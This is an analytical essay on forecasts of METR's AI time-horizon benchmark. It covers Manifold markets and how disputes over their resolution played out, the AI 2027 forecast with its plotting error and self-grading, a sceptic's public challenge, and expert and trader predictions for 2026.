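log₂(137/92) ≈ 0.574 doublings

113 days / 0.574 ≈ 197 days, or about 6.5 months

By then more than four months had passed since o3's release, so Usaar33 assumed the market should already resolve yes and bought 80 mana of "yes" shares.

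GPT-5 would have been on a six-month doubling time if its horizon had been just four minutes longer, at 141 minutes instead of 137. Another trader objected, correctly, that o3 had been slightly above the four-month trend, which makes growth from o3 look slow. The four-month rate, starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, gives 79 minutes for o3's release date, and growth from 79 minutes to GPT-5's 137 implies a doubling time of 4.7 months. *tdko's Shortform* relays that GPT-5 could have reached 161 minutes without spurious failures, which would make the doubling time from o3 about 4.6 months.

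### The rule of 30 November

plex settled the method only on 30 November, with an apology for not having specified it earlier. According to Manifold's summary of the new rule, the market would use the 50% time horizon. It would resolve yes if, for four consecutive months, no newly released model had at least twice the record horizon of six months before its release.

The table applies this rule to the values METR first published. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3 had passed the test earlier in the year.

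| Model | Release | Record six months earlier | Needed | Horizon | Doubled? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | July | o1, 39 min | 78 min | 110 min | Yes |
| GPT-5 | 7 August | o1, 39 min | 78 min | 137 min | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 59 min | 118 min | 113 min | No |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 19 November | o3, 92 min | 184 min | 162 min | No |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November | o3, 92 min | 184 min | 289 min | Yes |

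The longest gap without a doubling was the 109 days between the releases of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, about two weeks short of four months, so the answer under plex's rule is no. If Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.5 in mid-December, the answer based on METR's 2025 values would have been yes.

Usaar33 asked what to do about months without a new record. One could compare the record at the end of each month with the record six months earlier, whether or not a new model had appeared. If models are dated by release, only October fails this test, but that still makes the answer no. GPT-5's time horizon of 137 minutes was less than twice o3's 92 minutes.

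A third trader, Mactuary, had proposed a similar rule in October. On Mactuary's reading, a new model had to reach 220 minutes, twice Grok 4's horizon, by 7 December. The final wording by plex required only 184 minutes, because o3 still held the record six months before any release in November or early December.

This exposes a flaw in plex's rule. A record stands until a better model appears, so the record from six months earlier may belong to a model that is considerably older. If Claude Opus 4.5 had scored just 184 minutes, it would have counted as doubling the record within six months, although doubling o3's record would have taken 7.3 months. If the record had grown from GPT-5 at METR's long-run rate of one doubling every seven months, it would have reached about 204 minutes by 7 December, which was also enough. The market could therefore resolve no even if growth had returned to the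 rate that plex called the baseline.

Usaar33 noticed the mismatch and suggested adjusting for the extra month. Usaar33 also proposed a simpler test, in which the market would resolve yes if no 2025 model reached 3.5 hours, roughly the time horizon expected by late November if it doubled every six months from o3. Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes, so the market would also resolve no under this test.

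### One year of data, different answers

Other details that plex hadn't specified at first could also have changed the answer.

| Reading | Calculation | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Growth from o3 to GPT-5, original suite | doubling time of 6.5 months | Yes |
| Growth from o3 to GPT-5, enlarged suite | doubling time of 4.5 months | No |
| plex's rule, 50% horizon, release dates | 109 days without a doubling | No |
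| The same, enlarged suite | Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 min, 242 needed | No |
| plex's rule, 50% horizon, METR's report dates | 135 days without a doubling | Yes |
| plex's rule, 80% horizon, release dates | no doubling from August to early December | Yes |

The two suites show opposite patterns of growth. On the original suite, the horizon grew slowly from o3 to GPT-5 and then quickly to Claude Opus 4.5, with a doubling time of 3.3 months in the second period. On the enlarged suite, METR's January 2026 values give a doubling time of 4.5 months up to GPT-5 and 6.2 months after it, so the slowdown that Usaar33 saw in the summer appears in the autumn instead.

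The gap is longer when counted from METR's reports instead of the releases, because METR reported on GPT-5 on 6 August but on Claude Opus 4.5 only on 19 December. This result also depends on which of METR's values are used. On the values first published, Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell five minutes short of the required 118. METR's later values on the same suite, 122 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 56 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, do amount to a doubling, which would restart the count at the end of September and change the answer from yes back to no.

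If the question had used the 80% horizon, the answer would have been yes for a different reason. o3's 80% horizon was about 20 minutes, so a doubling required about 40 minutes, and neither of November's record holders reached that.

### What the prices say about expected slowing

Four stored copies show how the probability changed. None shows a resolution, so the table gives scores for both possible answers. The "no" columns are the relevant ones under the rule of 30 November.

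| Date of copy | Probability of yes | Traders | Brier score if no | Logarithmic score if no | Brier score if yes | Logarithmic score if yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 October | 79% | 15 | 0.62 | −1.56 | 0.04 | −0.24 |
| 30 October and 2 November | 84% | 16 | 0.71 | −1.83 | 0.03 | −0.17 |
| After 30 November | 18% | 18 | 0.03 | −0.20 | 0.67 | −1.71 |

The October traders' forecasts look either very good or very bad, depending on a rule that plex hadn't yet written when they traded. Their score therefore measures how well they guessed plex's decision as well as how well they predicted events.

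On Usaar33's reading, GPT-5 had already settled the question in August, so 79% wasn't a forecast of future progress. Mactuary's reading was on the page by 30 October, when Manifold showed 84%. On that reading, 84% would have been a forecast that there was only a 16% chance of a 220-minute model by 7 December, which implies a strong expectation that horizons would take longer than six months to double.

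The price could also reflect both how traders expected plex to read the question and whether they expected a slowdown. Suppose a trader gives a 60% chance that plex will adopt Usaar33's reading, and otherwise a 60% chance that no model reaches 220 minutes in time. The trader's probability of a yes is then 0.6 + 0.4 · 0.6 = 84%, even though the trader thinks a slowdown is only slightly more likely than not. The market had 16 traders and a total volume of 522 mana, so a few people could set the price. Usaar33's single purchase of 80 mana was about a fifth of all trading up to mid-October.

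The fall from 84% to 18% is just as hard to interpret, and it doesn't show that traders changed their minds about AI progress by that amount. plex's clarification ruled out the reading under which the answer was already yes, which alone should have lowered the price. Anthropic had also just released Claude Opus 4.5, and METR's measurement on 19 December met the condition for a no. The comments on the last copy seem to predate that measurement, since Usaar33 still expected no model to reach 3.5 hours, but the price could be from after it.

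Usaar33's comment is better evidence of an expected slowdown than any of the prices, because it names a value, 3.5 hours. METR's result for Claude Opus 4.5 was almost half a doubling above that. The expectation was understandable, since METR had just called GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's result "on-trend" and the record had less than doubled in the seven months between o3 and that model. But this is one trader's view, and it is weak evidence of what forecasters in general expected that autumn.

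### A question older than the measure

Jacob Pfau, another Manifold user, wrote the question *Sudden jump in AI long-horizon capabilities (1-4 hr version)* before any time horizons had been published. It would resolve yes if AI took less than a year to get from more than 50% performance on tasks of 15 to 60 minutes to the same performance on tasks of one to four hours. In his background note, Pfau described models as of mid-2024 as highly inconsistent on tasks longer than 15 minutes.

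He planned to rely mainly on reports from OpenAI, METR or other large AI organisations, and did not specify which tasks those organisations would use. He also promised not to bet. He invited suggestions on the criteria for a month, after which he would try to leave them mostly unchanged.

By September 2025, METR was reporting a single horizon for each model instead of success rates for ranges of task length. Pfau replaced each range with its geometric mean:

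√(15 · 60) = 30 minutes and √(1 · 4) = 2 hours

This fits METR's method well. The logistic curve is symmetric on a logarithmic time scale, so an agent with a 30-minute horizon fails 60-minute tasks as often as it completes 15-minute ones. If the tasks are spread evenly over the range on that scale, the agent's average success rate is exactly 50%. If more tasks were near the upper end, the agent would need a longer horizon to average 50%.

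Pfau chose the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had a horizon of 29 minutes, as the starting point. GPT-5 passed two hours in August 2025, about ten months later. Pfau said he would resolve the market to yes unless someone objected and suggested a better method, and he resolved it to yes on 3 September.

Pfau's starting model was one minute below his own threshold. On a strict reading, the period starts with the next record holder, o1, which came out in December 2024 with a horizon of 39 minutes. This shortens the step to about eight months, so the answer is still yes. The answer is also yes if a model has to reach 50% even on the longest tasks in each range. In that case, o3 was the first model above one hour, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet had missed it by a minute, and Claude Opus 4.5 passed four hours seven months after o3. But Pfau would then have had to wait until December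 2025 for METR's result.

The missing minute could have mattered if METR's estimate for GPT-5 had been slightly lower. At 115 minutes, which is well within the estimate's margin of error, GPT-5 would have fallen short of two hours, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max would have been the first model past that mark, in November 2025. That is 13 months after the new Claude 3.5 Sonnet but 11 months after o1, so the market's answer would have depended on which model Pfau started from.

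Going from 30 minutes to two hours takes two doublings, which would have taken 14 months at METR's long-run rate. Doing it in under a year requires an average doubling time of less than six months, so Pfau's market tested the same rate as plex's, but over a longer period. Pfau's market resolved yes in September, which is compatible with the high price on plex's market in October because the horizon had grown quickly since October 2024 but more slowly from o3 to GPT-5. Only seven people traded on Pfau's market, and the stored copy shows no price from before the resolution, so there is no probability to score.

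### What a horizon question has to specify

Before trading begins, question writers can prevent most of these disputes by specifying the success rate, the version of the task suite, whether a model counts from its release or from METR's report, and, for questions about growth, how to calculate the rate. The market on the longest horizon for August 2026, for example, uses the 50% horizon and counts models released by 31 August, with two more months for METR to report. Manifold also states which answer wins if a value falls exactly on a boundary.

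For growth, Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?* uses a more careful definition, taken from AI Digest's survey for 2026. It considers only models that set a record when they came out. At each new record, one takes all record models from the previous 12 months and fits a straight line to the logarithm of their horizons by least squares. With natural logarithms and time in days, the doubling time is

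doubling time = ln 2 / slope

This method gives about 4.8 months for the seven record models from o1 to Claude Opus 4.5, using METR's first published values, and about 5.5 months without Claude Opus 4.5. Both are below six months. Including or leaving out one model changes this result much less than it changes a rate calculated from two neighbouring records.

The rules still leave room for judgement. A new METR suite replaces the old one if it is a clear successor with comparable difficulty, and Eli Lifland, who makes the final decision, may include models that METR measures after the end of the year. One trader pointed out that the enlarged suite raised the values for late 2025, so growth measured from them in 2026 would look slower. A 12-month fit would also largely smooth out a four-month slowdown, so it is poorly suited to plex's original question.

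## The AI 2027 forecast and a challenge to a sceptic

*AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027, appeared in April 2025 with a forecast of how the 80% time horizon would grow. With its authors' median inputs, the forecast gives about an hour for the end of 2025. METR had reported about 30 minutes by then, so the forecast was one doubling too high. It was probably about right counting GPT-5.2, which METR didn't measure until the following February. The curve most readers saw was higher because of a programming error.

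In the comments on the AI 2027 scenario, a sceptic agreed that he expected AI agents' time horizons to level off within a year rather than grow fourfold. Eight months later, METR reported that they had grown more than fourfold.

### Fifteen minutes, doubling faster and faster

In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) forecast when an AI company would have a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can do, but much faster and more cheaply. The simpler of their two methods extends METR's trend until the time horizon is long enough for such an AI. Jurkovic worked at METR.

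The AI 2027 forecast used the 80% horizon and started from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 15 minutes. Its median estimate of the doubling time was 4.5 months, with an 80% interval from 2.5 to 9 months. This was a judgement based on METR's long-run trend of about seven months, the faster growth since 2024 and a still faster trend on SWE-bench Verified.

The doubling time could also change. Lifland gave a 45% chance that it would stay constant, a 45% chance that each doubling would take 10% less time than the one before, and a 10% chance that each would take 10% more. AI Futures Project's *Beyond the Last Horizon* explains why growth might accelerate. People manage long projects by planning, learning and breaking the work into smaller steps. Once an AI has these skills, extending its horizon from one year to many years may require fewer new abilities than extending it from one second to one day. METR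 had similarly argued in its paper that an AI able to do everything human experts can do would have an infinite horizon, which steady doubling would never reach.

If the first doubling takes t₁ months and each later one takes d times as long as the one before, then n doublings take

time = t₁ · (1 − dⁿ) / (1 − d)

The simulations started in April 2025, nine months before the end of the year. With t₁ = 4.5 months, the three kinds of growth give the following 80% horizons.

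| Growth | End of 2025 | End of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Constant doubling time | 60 min | 6 h |
| Each doubling takes 10% less time | 65 min | 16 h |
| Each doubling takes 10% more time | 56 min | 4 h |

These figures leave out some smaller parts of the model, such as AI speeding up AI research. The acceleration, the most disputed assumption, adds only five minutes by the end of 2025. The doubling time matters far more. A doubling time of 2.5 months gives a year-end value of three hours, and one of 9 months gives 30 minutes. METR's year-end figure was therefore at the bottom of the range implied by Lifland and Jurkovic's interval.

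Because each doubling takes 0.9 times as long as the one before (d = 0.9), infinitely many doublings take only t₁ / (1 − d) = 45 months, so the horizon becomes infinite in January 2029. A physicist with the forum username titotal pointed out that this date doesn't depend on the starting horizon, so starting from 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes would give the same month.

AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* (2025) replies that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling time, because doubling speed should depend on how capable the AI already is. This is a reasonable fix, but it leaves the amount of acceleration to judgement. Lifland's intuitions about the difficulty of longer tasks implied d = 0.93 between hours and weeks and d = 0.7 between weeks and years.

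### The curve that readers saw

The graph on the *AI 2027* website shows a simpler curve, which was drawn to illustrate the scenario and didn't come from these simulations. In the scenario, superhuman coders arrive in March 2027. The curve was meant to show the time horizon reaching years by that month, with each doubling taking 15% less time than the one before.

In late 2025 they found that the code had mistakenly applied the 15% reduction to each doubling of the logarithm of the horizon, instead of each doubling of the horizon itself. If a horizon has doubled ten times from some baseline, doubling the logarithm takes ten more doublings, which multiply the horizon by 1,024.

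The mistake changed the shape of the curve. When the logarithm grows at a steady percentage rate, each doubling of the horizon still takes less time than the last, but the acceleration fades. After ten doublings, the next takes about a tenth less time than the one before, and after twenty, only about a twentieth less. A curve that accelerates less at the end has to rise faster at the beginning to reach the same point in 2027. This fits AI Futures Project's comparison, which found that the drawn curve was at the edge of the range of simulated paths in 2025 but close to them at the start of 2027. The corrected curve was also above the typical simulated path in 2025, but by much less.

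A rough reconstruction puts the corrected curve at 1.6 to 2 hours at the end of 2025, depending on whether growth starts in April or with Claude 3.7 Sonnet's release in February. It uses Lifland's median estimate that a superhuman coder needs a horizon of ten working years. If the horizon rises from 15 minutes to that level by March 2027, the first doubling takes about four months. The drawn curve was higher than the corrected one, so its year-end value probably exceeded two hours.

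titotal had already criticised the graph before anyone found the coding mistake, because it looked like a result of the model and wasn't one. Two of the scenario's authors had also used it to interpret new results. In April 2025, Scott Alexander wrote that OpenAI's newest models had landed on the faster curve, and Daniel Kokotajlo called the new data consistent with accelerating growth, though he added that it was far too early to tell.

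AI Futures Project apologised for the bug and for not using a simulated path. It argues that the graph understated its case, since the same results would have looked more impressive next to the lower, simulated path. This is right for those comparisons, but it also means the forecast most people saw in April later did worst.

### How the authors graded themselves

In February 2026, AI Futures Project graded the scenario's predictions for 2025. For each quantity, it estimated a pace of progress, where 1 means that reality kept up with the scenario and 0.5 means that it moved half as fast. In terms of time, this is

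pace = time the scenario needs to reach the observed level / time that actually passed

The dates in the grading fit this definition. In the scenario, AI goes from automating coding to superintelligence over the course of 2027, 21 to 33 months after publication. Dividing those figures by a pace of 0.65 gives 32 to 51 months, or December 2027 to June 2029. AI Futures Project gives late 2027 to mid-2029, before allowing for slower growth in computing power and research staff.

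The 80% horizon's pace was 1.04 relative to a central path from the April 2025 model and 0.66 relative to the curve originally drawn. The average pace across all quantitative predictions was about 0.65. These predictions included SWE-bench Verified scores and company valuations, which were behind the scenario, and OpenAI's revenue, which was slightly ahead.

Counting from 1 April converts the two grades for the horizon into dates. A pace of 1.04 means the horizon at the end of 2025 was at the level the central path would reach around 11 January 2026. A pace of 0.66 means the drawn curve had already reached that level by the end of September 2025.

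A pace can hide a large error if the forecast was for fast growth. For steady growth, the conversion is

error in doublings = (pace − 1) · doublings forecast

Progress at 0.66 times the forecast pace gives an error of −0.7 doublings if the forecast was for two doublings, and −2 if it was for six. The error is even larger when the forecast curve accelerates, because the months by which reality lags are those with the fastest forecast growth.

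### The same forecasts in doublings

A pace of 1.04 is hard to reconcile with METR's 80% estimates for the two November record holders, which were about 30 minutes or less. The central path reaches about three work weeks, or 120 hours, at the end of 2026, which implies a horizon of roughly one to two hours at the end of 2025. The horizon used for the grading must therefore have been roughly one to two hours too.

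The most likely explanation is that the grading included GPT-5.2. AI Futures Project told a reader that the cut-off was exactly the end of 2025, so GPT-5.2 qualified, and METR had published the model's result eight days before the grading. The grading also adjusts for the enlarged task suite. GPT-5.2's 50% horizon on that suite was 6.6 hours. If its 80% horizon was four to six times shorter, as METR found for earlier models, it was between 66 and 99 minutes. The next table uses 80 minutes, close to the middle of that range, alongside the 30 minutes METR had reported by the end of the year. It also includes METR's long-run trend, applied from April, as a baseline.

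| Forecast | 80% horizon at end of 2025 | Error against 30 min | Error against 80 min |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's long-run trend (213 days) | 37 min | −0.3 | +1.1 |
| Median inputs, constant doubling time | 60 min | −1.0 | +0.4 |
| Median inputs, each doubling 10% faster | 65 min | −1.1 | +0.3 |
| Corrected curve (reconstructed) | 1.6 to 2 h | −1.7 to −2.0 | −0.3 to −0.6 |
| Drawn curve | above 2 h | below −2.0 | below −0.6 |

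The forecasting model's prediction was too high for the horizons reported in 2025 and slightly too low for the best AI model released that year, while the drawn curve was too high in both cases. But the 80-minute figure for GPT-5.2 is only a rough conversion. If its 50% horizon were almost 11 times its 80% horizon, as with Claude Opus 4.5, its 80% horizon would be 36 minutes, and the forecasting model's prediction would again be clearly too high.

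The measurements are too imprecise for the second decimal of the 1.04 pace to mean much. With a doubling time of 4.5 months, a measured horizon half a doubling higher or lower would change the pace over nine months by 0.25, and METR's interval for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 80% horizon was more than three doublings wide.

The starting date also affects the result. In December 2025, AI Futures Project used GPT-5's 80% horizon of 26 minutes to check its forecast doubling time. It got about seven months when counting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's release, in line with the long-run trend, and about four when counting from the forecast's publication on 1 April, in line with the recent trend. But the second calculation counts 3.2 months from publication to GPT-5's release on 7 August, and the actual gap was 4.2 months. Correcting this gives a doubling time of 5.3 months, between the two trends. By December,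 the authors had raised their median for the doubling time from 4.5 months to between 5.5 and 6.

### How far to trust the grades

AI Futures Project graded its own forecast and had some freedom in how to do so. In one respect it chose the harsher method. Because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, it averaged over categories, which gave a pace of 0.58 to 0.66. Averaging over the individual predictions would have given a mean of 0.75 and a median of 0.84. It also reported the poor grade for the drawn curve next to the good one for the central path.

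The central path is the weaker part of the grading because the authors presented it only in late 2025, when they already knew most of the year's results. They did choose it by a mechanical rule, taking the simulations that reach a superhuman coder in March 2027 and picking the one closest to all the others. The model's inputs had also been public since April. The 1.04 is therefore a grade for the model as published, and the 0.66 is for the forecast as communicated. Someone who had relied on the website's graph in April would have expected much longer horizons than METR found.

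One reader also pointed out that on the April graph, Agent-1, the scenario's AI system of late 2025, seemed to need an 80% horizon of a week to a month. No real system was close to that, yet the authors graded most of their descriptions of Agent-1 as correct. This is a fair criticism of the grades for the written predictions, which depend far more on judgement than the grade for the horizon does.

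Another reader was surprised by the low grade for how much AI speeds up AI research. The authors replied that they had overestimated this speed-up for early 2025, before METR's study found that AI tools slowed experienced programmers down. They now think the speed-up at the end of 2025 was about what they had assumed for the beginning of the year. They consider the grade arguably too harsh because there was real progress from a lower starting point.

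An outside check supports the better of the two horizon grades. *sorenj's Shortform* fitted a trend to METR's data starting with Claude 3 Opus and found progress still fairly close to the *AI 2027* track, although the second half of 2025 had felt slower. Commenters replied that this was the easy part of the scenario to predict.

The forum post *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* refits METR's results with several shapes of growth and concludes that the data can't distinguish between them. It also argues that METR's 80% horizons are off by an order of magnitude, or 3.3 doublings. If that is right, the errors in the table measure very little beyond how well the forecasts matched METR's published numbers. AI Futures Project partly agrees. It says that it believes in accelerating growth mainly because of conceptual arguments and that METR's data are weak evidence either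 way.

### Fourfold growth within a year

In the first half of April 2025, a commenter on *AI 2027* challenged a sceptic who had predicted that there would be no superhuman AI engineers before 2030. The sceptic was probably Cole Wyeth, who later wrote of a bet with Kokotajlo. The commenter gave a 50% chance of superhuman coders by mid-2028, which matches Kokotajlo's forecast at the time, and asked for a disagreement they could settle before 2027.

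He suggested one himself, asking whether the best version of METR's benchmark a year from then would show horizons levelling off instead of growing at least fourfold. The sceptic said yes, but he was less sure that growth would stay below fourfold in one year than that it would stay below roughly 16-fold in two. He found it hard to imagine a four-hour programming task that couldn't be done in one hour.

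The questioner then said they would expect advanced AI significantly later if horizons fell behind METR's trend, and the sceptic said they would become very worried if the trend continued. They disagreed clearly and in public, but in this exchange they named no stake or judge, gave no odds or probability that could be scored, and didn't say who would be right if growth was, say, threefold.

The record at the time was Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 59 minutes, so fourfold growth would have raised it to 3 hours 56 minutes. Reaching that in a year takes a doubling time of six months. On METR's long-run trend, with a doubling time of seven months, horizons grow by a factor of 3.3 in a year, so the sceptic could have been right about the fourfold threshold even if the old trend had continued. On the four-month trend, horizons grow eightfold in a year.

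| Date | Record 50% horizon | Growth from 59 min |
|---|---|---|
| 19 November 2025 | 2 h 42 min | 2.7-fold |
| 19 December 2025 | 4 h 49 min | 4.9-fold |
| Mid-April 2026 | 11 h 59 min | 12-fold |

The sceptic was wrong about the first year by a wide margin. Growth passed his threshold of two doublings (fourfold) with Claude Opus 4.5, four months before the deadline, and reached 3.6 doublings with Claude Opus 4.6. His second claim was also in doubt, because growth was already close to the four doublings (16-fold) for which he had allowed two years.

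The two hadn't specified a success rate, but the result at the deadline doesn't depend on it. The longest 80% horizon in April 2026 was 1.5 hours, six times Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 15 minutes, though on a different task suite. The success rate would have mattered at the end of 2025, because METR's reported 80% record had only doubled by then.

The size of the growth is less certain than whether it exceeded fourfold, because METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.5 is wide. But growth measured with Claude Opus 4.6 was 12-fold, which would have to be too high by more than a factor of three for the true growth to be below fourfold.

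Another commenter said the question wouldn't settle his disagreement with the scenario, because he expected real-world performance to fall further and further behind METR's benchmark. Longer horizons on the benchmark can't disprove that. He could imagine the best model passing METR's eight-hour tests within 21 months, which works out at a doubling every seven months, and models actually passed them in ten months.

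### What both sides thought in December

In December 2025, Wyeth reviewed his predictions and wrote that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max could handle longer tasks than he had expected. He increasingly trusted "straight lines" such as METR's in the short to medium term because they had continued without speeding up or slowing down, and he thought this meant he might lose his bet with Kokotajlo. He still thought acting independently over long periods was a hard problem for AI.

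Kokotajlo had moved in the other direction. According to a comment under *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, he noted a likely return to seven-month doublings when someone added GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to the scenario's graph. He also told Wyeth that progress had been somewhat, though not dramatically, slower than both the *AI 2027* forecast and his own expectations.

This was a fair reading of the 80% horizon, which the graph shows. That horizon had taken almost nine months to double from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The timing was unlucky for the 50% horizon, because METR's result for Claude Opus 4.5, published on 19 December, was well above the seven-month line. Wyeth mentioned that model's score on SWE-bench Verified but not its horizon, which suggests that he wrote before METR published the result.

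### Other predictions from early 2025

Few other people gave numbers that imply a year-end horizon. In April 2025, AI Futures Project summarised METR's findings for a general audience as horizons of about 15 to 60 minutes that double every three to seven months. Nine months of growth at those rates would take the 80% horizon from 15 minutes to between 37 minutes and 2 hours, and the 50% horizon from 1 hour to between 2.4 and 8 hours. METR's 50% record of 4 hours 49 minutes was close to the middle of its range, measured in doublings, while the 80% record of 30 minutes was just below the bottom of its range.

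Taylor's *2025 in AI predictions* collects dozens of dated statements by researchers, executives and commentators. None of them gives a time horizon for the end of 2025. The few that mention horizons are about 2026 or later, or about the growth rate. Most of the predictions about 2025 that could be checked overestimated AI. For example, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei said in early 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, which Taylor counts as false in the relevant sense. Taylor warns that the sample is skewed, because people who make striking predictions about the near future tend to be the ones who expect the most from AI.

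## Later forecasts of the same measure

Between September 2025 and May 2026, Manifold traders, METR employees and professional forecasters also predicted time horizons for 2026. Their forecasts help to show whether people tend to underestimate time horizons, which one year of results can't establish. Most of their central estimates implied that time horizons would double every five to seven months, although the longest time horizon METR had measured doubled about every four months during 2025.

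On 8 May 2026, METR reported a 50% time horizon of at least 16 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. This already exceeded the central estimate for the end of August in every stored copy of the main market. But METR's suite has too few long tasks to show how far above 16 hours the model's horizon is, so the size of several forecast errors is unknown.

### Expectations for August 2026 fell, then rose

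Josh You's follow-up to his February market covered models released by 31 August 2026, with values reported by 31 October. Traders could choose among six ranges, from under 6 hours to 24 hours or more. The medians below assume that the probability within each range is spread evenly on a logarithmic scale.

| Date of copy | Traders | METR's record at the time | Median for August 2026 | Probability of 8 to 12 hours | Probability of 16 hours or more |
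|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 September 2025 | 13 | 2 h 17 min | 11.5 h | 22% | 30% |
| 14 October 2025 | 17 | 2 h 17 min | 10.1 h | 27% | 22% |
| 16 December 2025 | 26 | 2 h 42 min | 8.9 h | 25% | 15% |
| 7 February 2026 | 32 | 6.6 h | 12.6 h | 32% | 21% |

The lowest median comes from a copy of the Manifold page from 16 December. A second copy from the same day shows almost the same median, 9.0 hours. Claude Opus 4.5 had been available for three weeks by then, but METR did not add it to its results until 19 December.

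METR's autumn reports explain the fall well. Manifold's median in September implied a doubling every 5.5 months from GPT-5's 2 hours 17 minutes. At that pace, the record should have reached 3.5 hours by 19 November, when OpenAI released GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR measured 2 hours 42 minutes, which is 0.38 doublings less. The traders' median fell by almost the same amount, 0.37 doublings, from September to December. The traders apparently kept the same growth rate but applied it from the lower value.

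Manifold traders reacted less strongly to good news. The growth rate they assumed in December, applied to Claude Opus 4.5's 5 hours 20 minutes on the enlarged suite, gives about 17 hours by the end of August. The market's median on 7 February was 12.6 hours, nearly half a doubling lower. Traders may have considered Claude Opus 4.5's result lucky. They also had only three days to react to GPT-5.2's 6.6 hours, and a market with 32 traders can be slow.

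Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.6 two days before the date of that copy. METR first estimated the model's time horizon at 14.5 hours, which exceeded the traders' median for August more than six months early. METR later corrected the estimate to 11 hours 59 minutes, just below that median.

### Whether Claude Mythos Preview counts

The latest stored copy of You's market is from February, so it doesn't show how the market resolved. The outcome depends on whether Claude Mythos Preview counts as "released" by 31 August, and the market's rules don't define that word. METR describes its results page as covering public models and says it publishes a value once a model is public, which favours counting it. However, METR lists the model as "Claude Mythos Preview (early)", which suggests that it tested an early version.

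If the model counts, the answer is one of the two highest ranges, 16 to 24 hours or 24 hours and more, because "at least 16 hours" fits both. If the model doesn't count, the longest horizon on METR's results page is Claude Opus 4.6's, which is one minute below the 12-hour boundary between ranges. The table gives the traders' scores for both cases, with the two highest ranges treated as one answer.

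| Date of copy | Error if Mythos Preview counts | Logarithmic score | Error if Claude Opus 4.6 decides | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 September 2025 | at least +0.5 | −1.20 | +0.1 | −1.51 |
| 14 October 2025 | at least +0.7 | −1.51 | +0.2 | −1.31 |
| 16 December 2025 | at least +0.8 | −1.90 | +0.4 | −1.39 |
| 7 February 2026 | at least +0.3 | −1.56 | −0.1 | −1.14 |

An even spread over the six answers would have scored −1.10 in the first case and −1.79 in the second. In every copy, the traders did worse than this baseline if Claude Mythos Preview counts and better if it doesn't. Counting the model seems more natural, since METR treats it as public. It is also a better way to judge what traders expected of AI progress, because the model existed well before the deadline.

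METR probably didn't add later models to its results page in time to change the answer. In May, the page still had no values for several recent releases, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Metavert found on 6 October that the last logged update was still from 8 May. METR's next large update came on 20 November, almost three weeks after the market's closing date.

### What METR's staff and traders expected by December 2026

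By mid-December 2025, Nikola Jurkovic, who had worked on the *AI 2027* timelines forecast, had informally polled his colleagues at METR about how long the 50% horizon would be at the end of 2026. On average, they gave a 68% chance that it would pass 16 hours and a 29% chance that it would pass 32 hours. Ten people answered one question and twelve answered the other, and about half were technical researchers. Jurkovic thought the sample was close to representative of METR, though perhaps slightly more inclined to expect fast progress.

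Interpolating between the two answers gives a median of about 22 hours. Reaching that from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 2 hours 42 minutes requires the time horizon to double every 4.4 months. One reader found the forecast far above the trend, and another pointed out that growth since o3 had returned to a doubling every seven months. The growth rate forecast by METR's staff implies nearly 12 hours by the end of August, compared with 8.9 hours in the forecast Manifold's traders made at about the same time. Some of the staff may have known unpublished results, since METR was about to report on Claude Opus 4.5.

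The percentages apply only if METR reports something comparable to its current measure. The staff put the chance of that at around 60%, because METR had too few tasks longer than eight hours and might not manage to add enough. Multiplying the two averages gives a roughly 41% chance that METR would report a comparable value above 16 hours.

On 1 February, the 30 traders on Manifold's *Best METR 50% Time Horizon in 2026* gave a 71% chance to a measured horizon above 16 hours, with a median of about 20 hours. Their market had no condition about comparability, and METR had enlarged its suite in the meantime, so they had some reason to be more confident. The market's page quotes the staff poll, so the two forecasts aren't independent.

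The dispute about releases does not affect this market, because any AI system that METR measures by the end of 2026 counts. Claude Mythos Preview therefore met the thresholds up to 14 hours, each of which traders had given a probability of at least 79%. It is less clear whether it met the 16-hour threshold, because the market requires more than 16 hours and METR reported at least 16.

### Cotra's forecast and her revision

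Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the 2025 survey, published her forecasts for 2026 on 14 January. Her median for the longest 50% horizon METR would report by 31 December 2026 was 24 hours, and her 20th percentile was 15 hours. She thought the true horizon at her 80th percentile would probably be about 40 hours, too long for METR to measure accurately.

Cotra explained in *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* that horizons had doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 to 2025, which implied slightly less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. She raised this to 24 hours because growth might have become faster. Doubling every four months from Claude Opus 4.5 onward would give about 47 hours, above her 80th percentile, so she considered it unlikely that the pace of 2025 would continue for another year.

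Within weeks, she called her forecast much too conservative. She now guessed that by the end of the year, agents would have a time horizon of over 100 hours on the kind of software tasks in METR's suite, at least four times her first median.

| Forecast for the end of 2026 | Starting value | Central estimate | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR staff, by mid-December | 2 h 42 min | about 22 h | 4.4 months |
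| Cotra, 14 January | 4 h 49 min | 24 h | 5.7 months |
| Manifold traders, 1 February | 5 h 20 min | about 20 h | 6.8 months |
| Cotra, revised | 12 h | over 100 h | less than 3.5 months |

The doubling times are measured from the release of the model that provides the starting value. They suggest that Cotra's new forecast needed little acceleration in time horizon growth. Most of the change in her forecast came from replacing a long-run growth rate with one close to the recent pace, and from starting at 12 hours instead of five.

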